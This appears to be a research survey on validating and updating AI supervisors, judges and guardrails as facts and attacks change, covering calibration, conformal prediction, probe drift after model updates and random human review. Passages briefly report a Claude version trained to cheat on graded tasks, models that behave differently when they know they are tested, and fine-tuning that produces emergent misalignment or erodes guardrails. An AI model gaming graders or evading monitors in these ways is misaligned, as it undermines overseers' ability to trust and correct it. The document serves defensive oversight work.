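| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 82% | 76% |

These gains are large, but the guardrail has only two possible verdicts, so predicting that one is wrong is the same as giving the other. The 84% is therefore also the accuracy GPT-5.4 would have had as the guardrail, and much of its gain may come from replacing a weak guardrail with a far more capable model. The Phi-4 results are more impressive because Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, still improved on a guardrail with 20 billion.

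The second models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Even in the best case, confidence and accuracy differed by 21 points on average. Their rankings of verdicts by reliability were more useful. By accepting only the top-ranked verdicts, an operator using the best second model for each guardrail could keep 24–36% of verdicts with an error rate of 10%, or 38–52% at 15%. People or another system would have to handle the rest. Faulkner and colleagues found these cut-offs using the right answers for the test data, which an operator facing a new tactic would not have. They also did not select attacks newer than the guardrails, so CorrectGuard is better evidence about unfamiliar kinds of attack than about later ones.

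### Recognising events after the cutoff

When facts or rules change, a supervisor could flag a case simply because it concerns something that happened after its training. Pęzik and colleagues told models to write "I don't know" if they did not know the answer to a question about the news. The table shows how often the models declined to answer.

| Model | Events before the first measured drop in knowledge | Events after the last measured drop |
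|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29% | 95% |
| Grok-4 | 7% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 13% |

An operator could rely much more on Claude than on GPT-OSS to decline to answer when it lacks information. GPT-OSS attempted about two-thirds of the questions about events it had little or no information on.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* reports similar results for share prices, economic statistics and interest rate decisions. GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of every fact from after its measured knowledge cutoff, while Llama-3.3-70B disclaimed 78% and kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters past its own cutoff. But GPT-5 also disclaimed 46% of the facts from before its cutoff, even though it picked the right value for 75% of those. A supervisor this cautious would catch the cases that are too new for it, but would also refer many cases to people that it could have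 settled itself.

These questions named a date or a recent event. Models seem much less likely to notice that a question goes beyond their training when it is indirect, and most of the questions a supervisor faces are indirect. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. It applied older American standards and gave no hint that they might be out of date, although the EU had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024.

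In Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues' *AbstentionBench* (2025), more accurate models were less likely to abstain on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training. Across the whole benchmark, which also covers vague and unanswerable questions, training models to reason reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and GPT-5's caution suggests that newer ones do better, at least when the question gives a date.

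Models may not reliably check dates. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) told models to use only what people knew by a certain day. The models used later facts more often when this instruction came after the question instead of before it, though its meaning was the same. Training two small models to criticise answers that used later facts reduced such errors by about 40 percentage points. Developers might similarly train a supervisor to identify the facts in a case that could have changed since the supervisor's training cutoff.

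### Confidence on unfamiliar work

Operators often correct a judge's confidence with a formula fitted to past cases, such as one that turns a stated 90% into 75%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether such corrections carry over to new kinds of work. Eight small judges estimated the probability that an answer was right in eight fields, including mathematics, programming and summarising. The researchers fitted each correction in one field and applied it in another.

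| Correction | Made confidence worse, fitted in the old field | Made confidence worse, fitted on 16 cases from the new field |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling (two adjustable numbers) | 34% of transfers | 12% |
| Temperature scaling (one adjustable number) | 13% | 9% |

The abstract compares the 34% with the 9%, which combines the benefit of new labels with the benefit of a simpler formula. With the simpler formula, the new labels made only a modest difference. Still, labeling 16 answers takes little work, and it also helped in a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model's confidence was more accurate to begin with, and Platt scaling from another field made it less accurate on average, while 16 new labels improved it.

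Afrin and Shihab also prove that no correction can work in general without new labels, for much the same reason as in the impossibility results on accuracy. Suppose the judge sees identical new cases in two situations, but a quarter of the answers are right in one and three-quarters in the other. Without labels, it must state the same confidence in both, so its confidence is off by at least 25 points in at least one of them.

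A judge's calibration can fail even when the cases look familiar. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that the prompts can stay the same while a new model answers them in a different style. If the judge favours long answers and the new model writes longer ones, the same score will indicate a worse answer than it did before.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns confidence scores into a guarantee without assuming that they are calibrated. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the standard algorithm, which the company could apply to its judge as follows:

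1. Take the 500 past changes with known answers. For each one, record 1 minus the probability that the judge gave to the right verdict. A high score means that the right verdict surprised the judge.
2. For a 99% guarantee, sort the scores from low to high and take the 496th (99% of 501, rounded up). Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new change, keep every verdict with a score of 0.70 or less. If the judge says 80% approve and 20% reject, the scores are 0.20 and 0.80, so only "approve" stays. If it says 60% and 40%, both stay.
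4. Act if exactly one verdict is left. Otherwise, send the case to a person.

The remaining verdicts will include the right one at least 99% of the time if the old and new cases are exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that this means shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. If the cases are exchangeable, the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so its chance of falling in the lowest 496 is 496/501, or 99%. HAWK in September breaks this assumption. The right verdict is now "reject", but the judge gives it almost no probability, so the score is near the top of the ranking because of the date and not by chance.

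Even when the guarantee holds, it limits misses across all cases, including those the judge doesn't decide alone. If 60% of cases keep both verdicts, those can't count as misses, so the permitted misses, 1% of all cases, can all fall in the other 40%. The judge would then be wrong on 2.5% of the cases it decides. When Saeed and colleagues aimed for a 10% error rate under shift, their conformal method was wrong on 24.5% of the cases the smaller model answered and 12.1% of those the larger one answered. A stricter method, which learned to predict errors and certified a threshold on separate data, lowered these rates to 6.4% and 4.8% but answered fewer cases. Its error rate still exceeded 10% in eight of 54 individual tests.

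Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, recover a guarantee by adjusting the permitted miss rate after every case:

new rate = current rate + γ × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the kept verdicts left out the right one and 0 if they did not. With a target of 1% and their step size, γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the rate by 0.495 points and a success raises it by 0.005 points. It takes 99 successes to undo one miss. After three misses in a row the rate is below zero, and the judge sends every case to a person until the rate recovers.

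However the cases change, the average miss rate over T cases stays within about 199/T of the target at these settings, so after 19,900 cases it is certain to be within one percentage point. In tests on share prices, this method's miss rate stayed close to the target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed version failed on the shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

The right answer for a share price is known the next day, but a supervisor's operator has to find someone to determine the right answer, including for cases the supervisor did not flag. If people check a random one in 100 verdicts, it takes about two million verdicts to get 19,900 checked cases. The guarantee also applies only to the average. If HAWK appears in 1% of changes and the judge handles everything else correctly, the judge can miss every HAWK case and still meet its 1% target.

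### Plaut's argument for caution

Plaut argues that AI systems will always meet situations their training didn't cover, and that better training can't settle what to do in all of them. He imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. People can't watch every robot, and an AI supervisor may misjudge the vase too. He therefore wants AI systems to recognise unfamiliar situations, ask for help, and do nothing risky until it arrives.

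Simple instructions can produce some of this caution. Plaut's group told 12 language models to quit a simulated task if they could not rule out harm. Over 144 tasks, average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The group did not test a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so some of the safety gain may have come from the emphasis on safety rather than the option to quit.

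One objection to a supervisor that escalates everything new is that it hands the hardest work back to people who delegated because they lack time. Plaut accepts that requests for help could become unmanageable when there are too many AI systems per person. He replies that nobody should deploy systems in high-stakes work without being able to supervise them at least partly, though he expects commercial pressure to deploy them without that supervision.

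He and his co-authors also proved that an agent can come close to its mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes can't be undone. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, and that what it learns in one carries over to similar ones. The second assumption fails for HAWK, because identical code deserved approval in early July and rejection in August. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect requests for help to taper off when the rules keep changing.

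### What escalation costs

The seriousness of the objection depends on the numbers. Suppose, as before, that an AI judge is right on 95% of familiar cases and 60% of novel ones. If it gives 10,000 verdicts a day and a tenth of the cases are novel, it makes 450 mistakes on familiar cases and 400 on novel ones. Assume also that its warning signal rates a random mistake as riskier than a random correct verdict about 75% of the time, which is close to the better results in CorrectGuard. Each review takes three minutes, each reviewer works eight hours a day, and we optimistically assume that reviewers correct every mistake they see.

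| Mistakes flagged | Correct verdicts flagged | Cases to review | Mistakes missed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 850 | 0 |
| 20% | 2% | 353 | 680 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 20% | 2,340 | 340 | 14.6 |
| 80% | 40% | 4,340 | 170 | 27.1 |
| All | All | 10,000 | 0 | 62.5 |

About half of the first 353 reviews find a mistake. Between the second row and the third, reviewers find a mistake in one of every six extra cases, then one in 12 at the next step and one in 33 at the last. If a review costs $3 and a missed mistake costs $60, a review is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 5%, so the company should stop at the fourth row. To apply that rule case by case, it needs calibrated confidence. A good ranking is enough if it has two reviewers and wants to give them the riskiest cases.

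A perfect novelty detector would send 1,000 cases a day to human reviewers, who would find a mistake in 40% of them. This would take about six reviewers, so escalating every novel case would be worthwhile here, although it would miss the 450 mistakes on familiar cases. But if the number of verdicts grew tenfold, the company would need more than 60 reviewers for the novel cases alone.

A supervisor could escalate fewer items by sending people questions instead of cases. If the 1,000 novel cases come from 20 new developments, people have 20 questions to settle, provided someone can still supply the right answers. One decision about HAWK would cover every change that uses it, once the operator had added that decision to the judge's instructions. This works well for facts and rules, but less well for new tactics, where attackers vary each attempt, and for harder problems, where each answer needs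 its own check.

The operator also has to decide what happens while a case waits. Holding back a trial release for a day does little harm. A guardrail that blocks every unfamiliar prompt until someone has read it would mostly inconvenience honest people with unusual requests, and an attacker could fill the queue with strange but harmless prompts.

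## Should a validated supervisor be frozen or updated?

By September, the company's judge is wrong about HAWK, and the engineers can either freeze it or update it. If they freeze it, it keeps the weights, prompt and thresholds it had when they validated it in February. The test results still apply to the same judge, but the cases it now sees are different from the ones in the test. An updated judge could reject HAWK, but nobody would have tested it.

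How much of the old evidence still applies after an update depends on what the update changes. The table lists kinds of updates from least to most disruptive.

| Change | What usually still holds | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New policy text in the prompt | The model's general skill | Whether the judge follows the text, and whether other verdicts change |
| New threshold | The ranking of cases from safest to riskiest | The rates of misses and false alarms |
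| Added component, such as search or a second filter | The original supervisor's verdicts, if the component can't alter them | The combined verdicts |
| Fine-tuning | The test cases and their answers, but little about the model | Accuracy on old and new cases, confidence and thresholds |
| New base model | The test cases and their answers | Everything else |

The order is only a rough guide, especially for added components. If a second filter can block messages but never unblock them, the pair catches everything the first would catch alone, and the pair's false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the two filters' rates. Adding live search offers no such guarantees, because it creates a new judge.

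### New instructions in the prompt

One line telling the judge to reject HAWK would fix the September verdict if the judge followed it, and the engineers could delete the line if it caused trouble. In their test of image guardrails, Song and colleagues also used a paired score, which gives credit only if a model judges the same image correctly under both a policy that allows it and one that forbids it. Random guessing would score about 25%.

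Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6%, presumably because it nearly always gave the same verdict under both policies. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5%, and the researchers' own guardrail scored 72.1%. A guardrail with this problem can still score much higher on ordinary measures. One had an F1 score of 59% but a paired score of 3%. However, the models had to apply seven policies at once, which is probably harder than following a single sentence about HAWK.

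New text can also affect unrelated verdicts. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had AI judges score research proposals. When they added a note about a different proposal's flaws, one Qwen judge lowered its scores for sound proposals by 0.95 points on average, and its successor lowered them by 0.30. The engineers should therefore rerun their old cases even after a one-line change.

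### A frozen detector on a changing model

A supervisor can also go wrong when someone updates another model it depends on. For example, a probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, and scores how harmful the prompt looks. The operator sets a threshold that flags, say, 1% of harmless prompts. If the developer updates the language model, the inputs to the unchanged probe will change.

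*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested frozen probes on 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. It also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 tests in total. It measured ranking as the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The table shows four of the tests.

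| Update to the language model | Ranking, before and after | False alarms after the update | Harmful prompts caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base version to chat version | 91.7%, 91.1% | 15 times as many | 40%, 79% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 91.6%, 91.6% | 3 times as many | 42%, 57% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 97.8%, 97.3% | About a twentieth as many | 74%, 37% |
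| OLMo-2, one fine-tuning stage to the next | 98.6%, 98.6% | Almost unchanged | 83%, 84% |

Ranking changed by at most 0.6 points in each of the 18 tests. But false alarms at least doubled in ten of them, in the worst case rising from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts, and in one test the probe's detections fell by half.

An update can cause more false alarms just by shifting the scores. Suppose harmless prompts' scores follow a bell curve, and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so that 1% of them exceed it. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the prompts stay in the same order, but about 15% of the harmless ones exceed the threshold. An operator who rechecked only the ranking would miss this increase.

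The repair needs no new labels. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and moved the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. In all nine tests where they report it, the false-alarm rate on other prompts returned to within about 2% of its target. Detection didn't always recover fully. After the first update in the table, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% originally. The operator also has to protect the stored prompts, because an attacker who slipped ten well-chosen harmful ones into the 1,000 could leave the probe catching less than 2% of harmful prompts.

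Rankings are not always this stable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found large drops in ranking in 43–54% of tests after fine-tuning, against 1–3% after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports losses of 8 to 10 points on a small Qwen model. Duan's results probably differ from Shire and Kim's partly because Duan counted probes at six depths in each model, while Shire and Kim's main results come from the depth where each probe worked best. Shire and Kim also found drops of up to 10.6 points at other depths.

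Duan restored the rankings by mapping the updated model's activations back onto the old ones. In Shire and Kim's tests, one version of this method kept the ranking but missed the target false-alarm rate every time, so an operator who uses it still needs to check the threshold.

### A guardrail updated six times

A new threshold or an added instruction may not enable a guardrail to detect harmful messages disguised in unfamiliar ways, so operators turn to fine-tuning. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a guardrail that Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, deployed on 30 March 2026 and then updated six times. For each update, Sangfor's staff first confirmed a new kind of message that the guardrail misjudged and collected at least 30 examples. Language models then wrote about 4,000 harmful and harmless variants, and Sangfor retrained the guardrail on most of them. This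 took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the older manual process.

The table gives F1 scores.

| New threat, in order of update | Just before its update | Just after | After the sixth update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
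| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Requests disguised as role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The guardrail lost little of its earlier performance as it was updated. After the update for a given threat, its score on that threat never fell more than 1.5 points below where that update had left it. Its average score on six general safety benchmarks rose from 85.3 to 86.8, though its score on one of them dropped four points at the fourth update before mostly recovering.

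Sangfor's tests came from the same customer traffic as the examples that guided the training, which may inflate the scores. Three sets of attacks from other researchers' work are a fairer test. The original guardrail scored 71–82 on them, and the sixth update scored 92–97.

False-alarm rates are available for only two of the threats. The original guardrail wrongly blocked 17.8% of harmless messages about gambling and 66.9% of harmless role-play. After the updates for those threats, the rates were 1.5% and 1.7%. Despite its high false-alarm rate on role-play, the original guardrail had an F1 score of 84 there, which made role-play look like the least urgent of the six threats. The harmless messages were mostly difficult cases, so these rates don't show how often each version blocks ordinary messages, which is what most customers would notice.

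Updating the guardrail for one threat did little to prepare it for the next. On the last five threats, earlier updates raised scores by about 7 points on average, and the updates for those threats then added another 36. Even a guardrail that learns quickly therefore remains vulnerable to a new threat until someone notices that the guardrail is missing it.

Small losses on ordinary cases can also cancel out a large gain on one threat. Suppose a threat makes up 1% of messages, and an update raises accuracy on it from 20% to 99%. That adds 0.79 percentage points to overall accuracy. If accuracy on everything else falls by 0.8 points, the guardrail makes about as many mistakes as before. The update is then worthwhile only if missed threats do more harm than the new mistakes. A test of 500 ordinary cases could easily miss a loss that small.

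Sangfor normally puts a new version into service only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Because the rule compares each version with the one before, the losses could add up. Over the five updates after the first, the rule would have allowed the score on classical Chinese to fall by 25 points. Adding a comparison with the best score so far would prevent that.

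### What fine-tuning can damage

Sangfor retrained from the same base model each time, using examples of every earlier threat as well as the new one. A guardrail can lose its original ability if an operator fine-tunes it on new material alone. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned guardrails on 2,000 harmless, general instruction-following examples. Granite Guardian refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before the fine-tuning and none afterwards. WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one.

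The test was small and counted refusals by keyword, although guardrails are normally used to classify. Granite Guardian didn't comply with the harmful prompts either, and all its answers were off-topic or incoherent. An operator would notice that quickly but could more easily miss WildGuard's decline.

Sangfor's results suggest that forgetting is avoidable. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 1,000 labelled safety cases as conversations and records of agents' actions. Fine-tuning on these raised a small guardrail's F1 score by 45 points on unfamiliar formats and lowered it by 0.35 points on older tests. The training examples were still safety cases, which probably explains most of the difference from Hossain and colleagues' result. Easy training examples matter too. When Sangfor updated its guardrail for gambling using only examples that the guardrail found hard, the guardrail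 caught 90% of harmful messages instead of 99%, and false alarms rose from 1.5% to 8.8%.

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training examples. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave harmful answers on other subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Retesting a supervisor on its old cases and the new threat might miss such a change, because neither set of tests would be designed to detect it.

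*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trains models to answer harmless requests that they had wrongly refused, then examines when they also become more willing to answer harmful ones. An operator who fine-tunes a guardrail to reduce false alarms is making a similar change and should measure again how often it misses harmful content. Screening the training data for harmful content isn't enough, because harmless examples can also weaken safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier research in which harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics tended to weaken it most.

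### Replacing the base model

Operators often switch an AI judge to a newer model and keep the same prompt and pass mark. Zhang and Yang tested three such replacements on hundreds of research proposals, comparing which proposals each judge put in its top 30%. Some of the selected proposals change even when the same version scores everything twice, so the last column gives the extra change due to the new version.

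| Replacement | Average score | Top 30% that changed | Extra change due to the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so a manager who read a few of its explanations would have found nothing odd. It could still tell good work from bad on code reviews. The new Qwen and Gemma judges were better than their predecessors at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. That is a good reason to upgrade, but an operator would have to check which decisions had changed.

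A newer version isn't reliably better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay scoring. Agreement with human scores rose in two, fell in two and showed no clear change in one. Claude Sonnet improved from version 4 to 4.5, then got worse in 4.6. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found a robust gain between neighbouring judges only from the smallest Qwen3 model it tested to the next size up.

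The essay judges ran on a hosted platform under names that can later point to a different model. If an operator uses such a name, the judge can change even when the prompt and threshold stay the same. Freezing a hosted judge requires a fixed version that the provider promises not to alter.

Zhang and Yang suggest a test of about 200 calls before any replacement. It asks three questions in order:

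1. Do the scores bunch together so much that they no longer separate good work from bad? If so, don't use the new judge.
2. Has the order of the cases changed more than it does when one version runs twice? If so, rescore the old cases with the new judge, or keep the old judge.
3. Has only the general level of the scores moved? If so, adjust the scores or the pass mark.

When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, a short test of 48 proposals correctly indicated that the new judge was stricter but could still tell good proposals from bad. The two versions disagreed about whether a proposal passed in 12.5% of those cases, but in 33% of a larger set. A short test may therefore identify the kind of change but badly underestimate how many decisions it affects.

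### Checking a new version before it takes over

An operator can keep the validated supervisor frozen and update a copy. How soon the copy should replace it depends on how much worse the frozen version performs. Singh and colleagues' mathematics judges gained about four points from retraining, so there was time to test the retrained judges properly. Sangfor's guardrail scored 25 on false claims about territory, and waiting a month to replace it would have let many such claims through.

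In a **regression test**, engineers rerun the old cases on the new version, after updating the answer key where the right answer has changed. They should compare the verdicts case by case, because two judges that each get 480 of 500 cases right may disagree on as many as 40. Even if the new judge repeats all 480 right verdicts, the engineers can be 95% confident only that the update turns fewer than about 0.6% of right verdicts wrong. At 10,000 verdicts a day, that could still mean nearly 60 new mistakes.

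One option is to run the old and new versions together for a trial period. Both judge live cases, but only the old version's verdicts count, and people read the cases where the two disagree. If that is 2% of 10,000 cases a day, at three minutes each, the reading takes ten hours a day. In September this would have exposed the HAWK problem immediately, because the old and updated judges would have disagreed on every change that used HAWK. The method can't find mistakes that both versions make, and it tests a new guardrail mainly against attacks aimed at the old one.

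**Rollback.** If the new version fails in use, the operator returns to the old one. Sangfor's practice of retraining from the base model helps because the next version doesn't inherit the discarded version's weights. But a rollback doesn't recall software that the judge has approved, or undo what another model has learned from the judge's scores. It also brings back the old version's gaps in knowledge. If the engineers return to the February judge and prompt, the judge will approve HAWK again. They should store the HAWK instruction separately so that the rollback doesn't remove it.

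### Change control plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same dilemma with medical devices that use AI, because it reviews a device before sale and the manufacturer may want to improve it afterwards. The FDA can authorise future changes as part of the first application, through a predetermined change control plan (the law firm Ropes & Gray, 2024). The plan sets out the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). A manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers, though some other changes still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

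The company could have written a similar plan for its judge in February. Engineers might be allowed to add withdrawn schemes and published attacks to the prompt as long as the judge still got at least 475 of the 500 old cases right. They could switch to a fine-tuned version after running it alongside the old one for two weeks, but a new base model would need full validation. Writing the plan in advance makes it harder for them to lower the pass mark when an update they have spent a month on narrowly fails.

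A plan can specify how to respond to new attacks, even though it can't list them in advance. Sangfor's process works this way, and it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. The company's staff had to handle the other one, an attack in a language with little training data. Medical plans also have an outside reviewer. A general supervisor's plan would benefit from independent approval, because a company that approves its own plan can set the pass mark wherever it likes.

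Plans fit less well when a supervisor has a very broad job or runs on someone else's model. The FDA faces the same difficulty with generative AI medical devices, and in August it published a discussion paper on how to regulate them, announced in FDA (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* notes that a device can change through its underlying model, prompts, search methods or guardrails, and that its intended use is hard to limit. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* adds that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. The same concerns apply to a general AI judge.

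The paper is not yet policy. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it suggests shadow deployment as one way to confirm that a device works. This resembles the trial period with both versions. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. For an AI supervisor, that exchange makes sense only if someone can still tell which of its new verdicts are wrong.

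## Who supplies the right answers for new cases once an AI supervisor sets the standard?

Suppose the company decides in September to test its judge on recent software changes instead of February's 500. Someone has to know which of the recent changes deserved approval. The engineers stopped reading them months ago, so the only verdicts on file are the judge's own. Scored against those verdicts, the judge gets 100%, and its approval of HAWK counts as correct. If the engineers train a successor on the same verdicts, it will learn to approve HAWK too, and that will also be scored as correct.

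Engineers need right answers for new cases both to notice that a supervisor is out of date and to update it. After a handoff, the supervisor may be the only source of those answers, in which case the engineers would be checking and updating it with its own judgments.

Using the old supervisor as the answer key also penalises improvement. Suppose the old supervisor is right on 90% of cases and a better candidate is right on 95%, with independent errors. They agree on 86% of cases (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05), so the candidate scores 86%, while an exact copy of the old supervisor scores 100%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this bias in real AI judges, which underrated models more accurate than themselves. They also overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake.

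### Checking a random sample of live decisions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a method he calls counterfactual oversight to keep getting independent answers. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes an AI system that decides each case before a random draw determines whether people will label it. People label only a small fraction of the cases, and the system keeps learning from their labels. Since the system can't predict the draw, the cases people check can't differ noticeably from the ones they don't. If it does well on the checked cases, it must be doing well on the others. New tactics and new rules also appear in the sample about as often as they do across all the cases.

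The supervisor gives its verdict before anyone has labelled the case, so no label can leak to it. Each checked case is therefore a fair test before it becomes a training example.

Reviewers who don't choose cases at random can miss a problem entirely. Say the judge gives 10,000 verdicts a day, 1% of them on changes that use HAWK, and confidently approves every HAWK change. Reviewers who read only low-confidence verdicts will never see one. Complaints won't reveal the problem either, because the developers got the approval they wanted. If reviewers read a random 1% of verdicts, they will see about one HAWK change a day, and the chance of seeing none in a week is below 0.1%. Reading those 100 verdicts at three minutes each takes five hours a day.

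Live decisions are also better evidence than staged tests, because a model may behave differently when tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Even so, models with better test scores tended to do better in production.

Random sampling can easily miss rare dangers. If a new kind of attack appears once a day among the 10,000 cases, reviewers who read 1% will see it about once every 100 days. The operator can check risky categories more heavily, as long as every case has some known chance of selection and the averages are weighted to correct for the uneven sampling. Christiano thinks the full scheme is more than most applications need. It seems better suited to guardrails, since attackers will look for whatever the reviewers never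 read.

Random selection makes the sample representative, but reviewers also have to know the right answer to label it correctly. An engineer who hasn't heard about the July attack will label the HAWK approvals as correct. On harder work, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites a warning from Bowkis and colleagues that flawed human judgment can let an automated researcher's errors pass undetected.

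Outside reviewers can at least be independent of the operator. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models from inside the company. One, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

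### Outcomes, proofs and tests

Later events show whether some verdicts were right, regardless of anyone's opinion, as when a company has to undo an approved change. This evidence arrives late, so recent verdicts look more accurate than they are. Suppose 100 of August's 5,000 approvals were wrong, and ten of those mistakes are discovered each month. An operator who counts all the other approvals as correct will measure 99.8% accuracy after one month, when the true figure is 98%. The newest verdicts always look the most accurate, even though a decline would appear in them first.

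Outcomes are also visible only for changes the judge approves. If it rejects a harmless change, the change never ships and nobody learns that it was harmless. The operator could let a few rejected changes through at random to find out, which is acceptable for a trial release but not for suspected malware. A bad outcome doesn't always mean the verdict was wrong. For example, approving HAWK was right in February, even though the scheme failed in July.

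A formal proof provides an answer at once, without a trusted judge. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. No reviewer had to trust the new version, because a program could check every step. People still had to confirm that the checked statement was the Riemann hypothesis, which is manageable for a famous conjecture but much harder for a claim like "this change is safe".

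Software tests share this limit. HAWK code signs files and verifies signatures in September just as it did in February, so it passes all its old tests. A new test could reject any change that uses a withdrawn scheme, but whoever writes it has to know about the withdrawal. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's results show how well AI systems can do once a suitable test exists. Their automated researchers worked on ten known failings of AI models, such as deception, and public benchmarks showed which fixes worked. The best automated methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But somebody had already identified those failings and built the benchmarks, and there is no benchmark for a failing that appeared last week.

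Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary version on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. A supervisor that learned to cheat in this way would be hard to validate, because validation is a graded task.

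### Second opinions from other AI systems

Operators could ask other AI systems to label new cases, which is cheap and fast, but the extra labels add less if those systems make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates how much they add by converting a group of judges with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones, using the same formula that applies to variants of a single tactic. The table gives the paper's results on 400 pairs of responses.

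| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All six frontier models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

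The three frontier models come from different companies, but a vote among them was only about a percentage point more accurate than one of them alone. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on about 4.8% of cases, which means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.6% of cases.

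Adding the five small models to the six frontier ones doubled the independent information. It also raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on these pairs and from 67.3% to 71.3% on a set of safety judgments. Part of the gain may come from having fewer ties, since six judges can split evenly and ties counted as wrong. GPT, Claude and Grok were still the most accurate group on these pairs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find out which errors the judges share and how best to combine their votes.

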